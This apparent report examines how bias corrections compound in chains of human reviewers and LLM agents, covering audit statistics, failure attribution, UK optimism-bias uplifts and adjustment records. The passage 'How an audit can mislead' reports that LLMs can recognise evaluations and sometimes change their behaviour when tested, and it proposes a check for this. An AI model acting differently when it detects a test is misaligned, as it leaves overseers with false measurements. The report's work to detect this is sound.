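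*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from different answers to the same question and noise from differences between questions. Repeated runs average out the first kind, but reducing the second takes more cases or a comparison on the same cases. Long and colleagues similarly separate variation caused by customer demand in the beer game from variation in the agents' own decisions. Because people remember earlier cases, an auditor testing them has to use similar cases instead of exact repeats.

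The number of cases needed to detect a shift in a link's average log ratio is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log ratios and δ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05 (a correction of about 5%), n is about 280. Such small corrections matter in a chain, because four 5% cuts leave the result almost 19% too low. A larger correction, the size of link 4's, would need only about 18 cases.

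Comparing two labels takes far fewer cases if the link processes each case under both. The next table assumes that four-fifths of the variance in the log ratios comes from differences between cases and the rest from random variation between runs. The shift to detect is again 0.05.

| Design | Cases | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each label | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| Same cases under both labels | 113 | 226 |
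| Same cases, five runs under each label | 23 | 230 |

The last design is useful when realistic cases are scarce, but it relies on the label having about the same effect on every case. If the effect varies, 23 cases may be too few to represent the chain's work. Pairing also helps less when more of the noise is random. In Wang's example, a benchmark of 164 programming questions, testing two models on the same questions and averaging repeated answers similarly reduced the smallest detectable difference, from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

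Many cases from one reviewer are evidence only about that reviewer. To draw conclusions about reviewers in general, the auditor needs many reviewers as well as many cases.

### Step 6: change one link and watch its neighbours

The earlier steps show how each link behaves now, but not how the links respond to each other. To find out, the auditor can have link 4 pass values on unchanged for a few months and keep measuring the other links. A similar chain without the change serves as a comparison, in case everyone's estimates shift for some other reason.

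In the worked example, the result would immediately rise from 67% to 82% of the truth. If the engineers then notice that budgets are more generous and stop padding, it would fall to 75%, because links 2 and 3 would still be correcting for the padding. This fall could be mistaken for the improvement wearing off.

The same test gives a rough estimate of how strongly the engineers respond. Removing link 4's cut reduces the total discount by 0.198 in logs, and the engineers reduce their padding by 0.095, about half as much. In the two-link model, that would make *a* about 0.5. The auditor can estimate *b* by changing the padding and measuring how much the reviewers' cuts change. If *a* times *b* is clearly below 1, the corrections should settle.

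How long to wait depends on the links. People need time to see the results of their estimates, while LLM agents with no memory between runs can't adapt unless a developer changes their prompts. Changing two links together after changing each alone is also useful, because the joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects, as it did with Gemini 3 in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

### Tracing errors through agent pipelines

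Researchers have developed automatic methods for finding the cause of a failure in a chain of LLM agents. Many look for a single "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The method in Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, works roughly like this:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible.
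2. It reconstructs which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It traces how errors spread and looks for loops in which agents made no progress.
4. It picks up to four suspect steps and has an LLM judge whether repairing each would have prevented the failure.

On a benchmark of 184 failed runs, the method found the correct step in 33% of runs from a hand-designed system and 50% of runs from automatically generated ones. These were the best step-level results among the methods compared, but they are too low for an auditor to rely on without checking. The method named the right agent more often, in 74% and 67% of runs respectively.

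A single decisive error is also a poor description of compounding corrections. In the worked example, suppose that repairing a link means having it pass values on unchanged, and that the chain fails if its result is too far from the truth. The supposed culprit then depends on how much error the auditor tolerates:

| Largest acceptable error | Links whose repair would rescue the result | Decisive error |
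|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 20% | link 4 | link 4 |
| 25% | links 2, 3 and 4 | link 2 |

With a limit of 25%, the rule flags the only link that made the estimate more accurate, because that link comes first. With a limit of 10%, it flags no link, although the result is 32.5% too low.

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Their expert annotators initially agreed only moderately on which step was responsible, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

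Methods that look for more than one error suit this problem better. *DCFA* (2026) describes an earlier project, TRAIL, that identifies every error in a run, and *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps. But these methods may also miss a 12% cut that has a sensible explanation. For numerical values, the table of factors is simpler and more informative. Error tracing is more useful for finding lost caveats, wrong instructions and other faults that don't show up as a ratio.

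### How an audit can mislead

Before trusting the results, the auditor can try the procedure on two programs, one that passes values on unchanged and one that cuts them by 10%. If the measured factors aren't close to 1 and 0.9, something is wrong with the logs or the calculation. This check can't show whether real links behave differently when they recognise a test.

LLMs can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language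 Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested, but also cases in which models changed their behaviour.

An auditor can compare a link's correction factor on inserted test cases with its factor on similar everyday cases, because calculating the factor doesn't require knowing the true values. If the two factors differ clearly, the link may be treating the tests differently.

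The values treated as true may be wrong. People may rush a job with a tight budget or leave overtime off their timesheets, so the recorded hours can understate the work. This error doesn't affect the correction factors, but it can reverse a link's forecast value added. Suppose the job in the worked example took 110 hours but staff recorded only 100. Then the engineer's estimate was exactly right, and link 2, which seemed to improve it, made it 15% too low. Incorrect labels caused the same kind of mistake in the code-review study, where many apparent overcorrections turned out to be good reviews.

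Averages can hide opposite errors. If a reviewer cuts one team's estimates by 20% and raises another's by 25%, and both teams send equally many, the reviewer's average factor is 1. Calculating a separate factor for each team would reveal the problem, as would averaging the absolute log ratios, which gives 0.22 here. Accuracy scores can also hide opposite changes. In the test of GPT-4o, the model got 39 of the 50 questions right both before and after the relabelling, because five answers became wrong and five became right.

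Finally, an audit that treats every correction as a fault will discourage useful ones. *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add* describes 703 forecast changes in which large cuts were more likely to help than large increases, as was also the case with the planners at four supply-chain companies. Its explanation is that companies check downward revisions carefully, while upward ones often come from pressure to meet financial goals.

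Before calling a cut an overcorrection, the auditor should therefore find out what the link knew. If link 4 had learned that the client had dropped a third of the work, a factor of 0.82 on that job would be too small a cut, and the original 100 hours would no longer be the right answer.

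## Setting rules for who adjusts and what is recorded

A link that cuts an estimate could pass on its reason with the estimate, so that an auditor doesn't have to ask for it. Somebody also has to decide who may correct for which bias, by how much and for how long. No one seems to have directly tested a full set of such rules in a delegation chain, so the case for them rests on arithmetic, experiments on related problems and what a few organisations already do.

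### Keeping the original value

An *adjustment record* is a note that travels with a value and states the original, each change, its reason and who made it. This one is for an engineer who needs 100 hours and submits 125:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Hours of engineering work, excluding testing |
| Original value | 125, from the engineer, 3 March |
| Change | × 0.80, by reviewer 1, 4 March |
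| Bias it corrects | Padding by the engineer |
| Evidence | The engineer's last 20 jobs took 80% of the submitted hours on average |
| Expires | After 20 more jobs, or when someone replaces the engineer or reviewer 1 |
| Comments | Reviewer 2: none. Reviewer 3: my own estimate is 105 |
| Current value | 100 |

With this record, the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already cut the figure. The next table shows the 100-hour job again with the same three reviewers, who all believe that engineers pad by 25%. In the middle column, reviewer 1 cuts 20% and the others leave the figure alone because the record shows the cut. The last column is the same, except that reviewer 1 bases the size of the cut on the engineer's past jobs.

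| Engineer's padding | No record | Record | Record, with the cut based on past jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 80 | 100 |
| 25% | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 100 | 156.3 | 100 |

The record prevents repeated cuts, but the first cut can still be wrong. The last row shows a risk of introducing records into a chain that already works. If the engineer has learned to nearly double every estimate to offset three cuts, removing two of them makes the budget 56% too high until the engineer adapts.

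Instructions can also record adjustments. The director who needs a report on Friday and asks for it by Wednesday could write "needed Friday, two days' margin included". The manager then has no reason to add more margin by asking for it by Monday. But staff may treat Friday as the real deadline and use up the margin.

Another risk is that the original value influences people even when they know it is wrong. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reviewer who sees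 125 next to 100 might similarly choose a higher number.

A chain can reduce this risk by showing the next link the current value and the biases already corrected, while keeping the original figure on record for anyone who needs it. The reason for each change should also stay visible, because the students who judged share-price forecasts kept more of an expert's adjustments when they could read the reasons for them.

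### One owner for each bias

Reviewers who knew about one another could share a correction, but it is simpler to let one of them make all of it. Under single ownership, each known bias has one owner. Only the owner may change the value to offset that bias, though the others can comment. The owner should be someone who sees how jobs turn out, and shouldn't be the person whose bias needs correcting. The same reasoning applies to margins. In the typhoon simulation, a small buffer saved money when only the importer held it, but cost money when all four firms did.

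The rule is harder to apply when biases overlap. One reviewer may be responsible for correcting "padding" and another for correcting "excessive caution about testing", although both labels refer to the same 15 hours. If each makes the one correction they are authorised to make, the chain corrects for those hours twice. This can easily happen with official cost estimates in Britain.

### How the British government corrects for optimism

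People who propose public projects tend to underestimate what they will cost. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to assessing spending proposals, therefore requires an explicit percentage increase, known as an optimism-bias uplift. The percentage should come from the organisation's own past forecast errors and those on similar projects. Organisations without such evidence can use the generic figures in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*:

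| Type of project | Starting uplift to capital cost | Target by the time of contract award |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 10% |

The starting uplift is the average past overrun for projects at the outline business case, a fairly early planning stage. The project team lowers it as it deals with the usual causes of overruns, and someone independent should verify the evidence before each reduction. The original estimate, the correction and the reasons for changing the correction stay separate, much as in an adjustment record.

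HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the 66% uplift to a £100 million project, raising the estimate to £166 million. The team then identifies a risk that could add £30 million and spends £10 million to prevent it. The uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the project's cost before the uplift rises to £110 million. Without the reduction, the estimate would include both the cost of preventing the risk and an allowance for it.

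Risks that the team can't prevent are more likely to cause double counting. The Green Book defines contingency as the remaining uplift plus the value of any remaining risk. Suppose the team can't prevent the £30 million risk, which has a 50% chance of happening and therefore an expected cost of £15 million. Read literally, the rule gives a contingency of £66 million + £15 million = £81 million. But the 66% is the average overrun of past projects, some of which presumably overran because similar risks materialised. The estimate may therefore count the £15 million twice unless the team first subtracts it from the uplift.

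Transport planners used to combine the two allowances in a similar way. The Department for Transport told them to apply the uplift to a cost that already included an allowance for identified risks. In July 2021 it changed the rule so that the uplift applies only to the base cost, as its *Forthcoming Change to TAG* (2022) explains.

In a worked example that the Department for Transport updated in May 2024, a road scheme has a base cost of £24.6 million. Adding the expected cost of identified risks brings it to £29.1 million, while applying the 23% uplift to the base cost instead gives £30.3 million. If planners made both adjustments by applying the uplift to the £29.1 million, they would get £35.8 million, 18% more than with the uplift alone. This difference doesn't measure how inflated the older estimates were, because the percentages have also changed.

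Allowances can also overlap between levels of an organisation. National Highways holds risk allowances both for individual projects and in a central reserve, and Britain's rail and road regulator wants it to avoid counting the same risk twice (ORR, 2026). These documents show that officials recognise the danger, but they don't measure how much double counting has added to budgets.

### Sizing corrections and letting them lapse

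Generic corrections can differ widely. A £10 million estimate for a software project at the outline business case rises to £30 million with the Treasury's 200% uplift, but to £15 million with the 50% that the Department for Transport recommends for IT projects. The categories aren't identical, since the Treasury's also covers new equipment and leading-edge work, but a gap this large is still a good reason for an organisation to use its own results.

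The Treasury's generic percentages are also old. They come from a study of 50 large projects carried out between 1982 and 2002, but the Treasury's 2026 example still uses the 66% figure. Estimators may have changed their habits since then, partly because they know about the uplift. The Department for Transport's figures come from a 2020 report that used data from 2,522 projects.

An owner with only a few finished jobs to go on faces the opposite problem, because the average may mostly reflect chance. The owner can then apply only part of the correction that the average suggests. If the aim is the smallest typical error, the share to apply, in logs, is

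share = n ÷ (n + k)

where n is the number of finished jobs and k is the variance of ordinary estimating errors divided by the variance of true padding between engineers. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.15 in logs. Then k = 0.09 ÷ 0.0225 = 4. If an engineer's past jobs suggest a 20% cut, the owner should apply half of it after four jobs, which is a cut of about 11%. After 16 jobs the share is four-fifths, and the cut is about 16%.

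This formula starts every engineer at a factor of 1, which is accurate only if engineers on average don't pad. If they typically pad by 10%, starting from that average would be more accurate for the group. But it would penalise an honest newcomer for other people's habits, and might teach the newcomer to pad. An organisation that wants honest estimates in the long run may prefer to start at 1 and accept a few generous budgets at first.

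A correction should lapse when the person or model making it, or the one it corrects, is replaced. Under this rule, the developer who asked an agent to search ten sources to get five would have gone back to asking for five when the new model arrived. The rule may also discard useful knowledge, since a new engineer in the same team may pad as the old one did, and a new model from the same company may share its predecessor's habits.

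With a new model, the owner can easily run the same test cases before it goes into use and set a new factor from the results. A new colleague can't do 20 jobs before starting work, so the owner has to begin with a guess and replace it as jobs finish.

Corrections can also shrink at set stages. The Department for Transport's uplift for roads falls from 46% at the first planning stage to 23% at the second and 20% at the third, because later estimates use better information. A chain could likewise reduce its corrections to estimates that engineers revise as work proceeds.

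### Capping corrections and seeing the source

The cap should apply to the product of all the correction factors in the record, not just to each one, because three links that each cut no more than 10% can together remove 27%. For example, the chain could allow a combined factor between 0.8 and 1.25, and send the value back to the engineer if the evidence supports a larger correction.

A rigid cap would also block some of the most useful changes, since planners' large adjustments to software forecasts tended to help more than their small ones. The cap should therefore apply only to corrections for presumed bias. If the client drops a third of the work, the engineer should make a new estimate, which becomes the new original value. Someone in the chain may try to present a hunch as new information, so the record should state what the information is and where it came from.

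Caps lowered costs in the beer game with LLM agents, and so did showing every agent what customers had bought. Showing the original figure to whoever is at the top of a chain is similar. A director who sees both the engineer's 100 hours and the final 51.2 can ask what happened in between, even if the reviewers' records are missing.

Downs recommended duplicate channels for this purpose, but direct access has drawbacks. It takes time, engineers may start writing estimates to impress the director, and the director may cut the figure again. Checking a random tenth of the jobs would save most of the time. If the chain halves every estimate, the first job the director checks will show it. The director should send questions back to the owner instead of changing the number.

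### When openness backfires

The most serious objection to this recording is that people may behave worse once they have been open about a bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest, and that the people they advised didn't discount it enough.

In the first experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read the suggestion and made their own estimate, earning more if it was accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The adviser's report disclosed this conflict of interest in one version but not in another.

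The second experiment, described in the dissertation, had 261 participants and used the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the houses had sold for about $190,400.

| | Interests aligned | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
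| Coins: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's pay per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by 20% for coins and 8% for houses. Cain suggests that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, which he calls "moral licensing". Or they may expect the estimator to discount the advice, and exaggerate to make up for it. In the second case, the sender is correcting for a presumed bias.

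Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure. In the house experiment, they cut it by about 10% on average, but they would have needed to cut it by about 25% to reach the true prices.

The harm to estimators is less clear than the change in advice. In the coin experiment, the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right because the exaggeration offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. But the estimates were more scattered, so the typical error grew. In the house experiment, the rise in the average estimate could have been due to chance (p = 0.23), but estimators earned over a third less, a statistically significant difference.

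Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the setting. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in further studies and again wrote that disclosure can backfire. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

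Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Feedback might help estimators learn how much to discount; it didn't in the two original experiments, but they had only two or three rounds with feedback. Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount, such as experienced lawyers and institutional investors.

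Unlike these disclosures, an adjustment record gives the size of the change. An estimator who is told "I earn more if you guess high" must still work out how far the adviser has exaggerated, whereas a link that is told "I multiplied 125 by 0.80" can undo the change exactly. The experiments also offer some reassurance about chains whose members want the same thing, since the advice, the estimates and the estimators' pay hardly changed when house advisers disclosed that their interests were aligned with the estimator's.

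But a record includes only the adjustments people disclose. It lists the engineer's 125 hours as the original value, although the engineer's honest estimate was 100. It also shows the engineer how large the cut is, which makes the cut easier to offset. A published uplift has the same weakness, because someone who wants approval for a £100 million road and knows that the Treasury's figures add 44% could submit an estimate of £69 million.

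Basing the correction on past outcomes doesn't solve this by itself. If the owner eventually removes all the padding that past jobs reveal, and the engineer offsets the whole cut and adds another 5%, the padding grows without limit, as in the two-link model. Averaging over more jobs only slows the growth. If the engineer offsets half of the cut and still adds 5%, the padding settles at about 10%.

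Giving engineers a reason to be accurate would work better than hiding the factor, which they can work out from their approved budgets. Because the record preserves the original value, the organisation can compare it with the hours the job took and judge engineers on the difference. This would penalise exaggeration, and such penalties limit exaggeration in the models by Kartik and colleagues. Managers would also have to stop punishing every small overrun, or engineers would still have good reason to pad their estimates.

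### Checks that don't change the number

The weakness of single ownership is that if reviewer 1 is wrong about padding, nobody else is allowed to correct the mistake. A chain shouldn't give up independent opinions to avoid compounding. If three people make independent estimates that are each typically off by 15%, their average is typically off by only about 9%. Three people who adjust the same figure one after another don't get this benefit.

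A second reviewer can check the owner's work as follows:

1. The reviewer reads the description of the job, but doesn't see the engineer's estimate or the owner's correction.
2. The reviewer writes down an estimate.
3. Someone else, or a program, compares it with the current value.
4. If the gap is too large, the value goes back to the owner, who keeps or changes it and records why.
5. If the reviewer still disagrees, the director decides.

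Suppose the reviewer's estimate and the current value both have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 in logs. If the chain queries every job where one figure is more than 1.5 times the other, about 6% of jobs will raise a false alarm. If the owner wrongly cuts every estimate by 20%, only about 20% of jobs will raise an alarm. Over 20 jobs, however, the average gap will be nearly five times its standard error, so a running average will reveal the mistake more reliably than any single comparison.

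The Department for Transport already uses a check of this kind. It advises planners to calculate both the uplifted cost and the cost based on identified risks, but to report only one. A large gap may mean the planners have misunderstood the risks, and they must be able to justify any remaining difference. In the road example, they attribute the gap between £30.3 million and £29.1 million to risks nobody had thought of, and report the higher figure.

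A chain that routinely chose the higher figure would add a new correction. If two estimates are both right on average and have independent errors of 10%, the higher one is on average 5.6% too high. The chain should decide in advance which figure counts and use the other only as a check.

Single ownership is meant for values that links can adjust. It is less suitable for safeguards that allow or block an action. If missing one dangerous request would be disastrous, several independent safeguards may each need the power to block it.

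### What agent protocols carry

In a chain of LLM agents, software can enforce rules that people would have to remember. To change a value, an agent could propose a correction factor and give a reason. A program would then check that the agent is responsible for correcting that bias, that the correction hasn't expired and that the total correction is within the cap. If so, the program would multiply the value by the factor and update the record. The chain then wouldn't depend on a language model to copy the record correctly into its next message.

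The common protocols leave developers to design their own adjustment records. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents exchange tasks and results. In their mid-2025 versions, both let developers attach extra data to a message, which could include an adjustment record. But neither defines standard fields for an original value, a correction factor or the sender's confidence, so an agent from another developer may ignore the record or drop it.

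Standards for provenance, the history of a piece of data, come closer. The World Wide Web Consortium published one, PROV, in 2013. It can record that the 100-hour figure is a revision of the 125-hour one and that reviewer 1 was responsible. It has no standard term for the bias that a revision corrects or for when the correction expires, though developers can add their own. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 proposal, extends PROV to the prompts, responses and tool calls of AI agents.

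Such a history would help an auditor find the step at which 125 became 100. It might not show whether the agent was correcting for padding or had learned something new about the job. If the history is kept in a separate database, the next agent may also make the same cut unless it checks there first.

Some chains also pass on an agent's confidence in its answer, and links can correct that too. Suppose the first agent is 90% confident, and five later agents each reduce the figure they receive by a tenth because they presume that models are overconfident. The last agent passes on 53%, although none of the five has found anything wrong with the answer.
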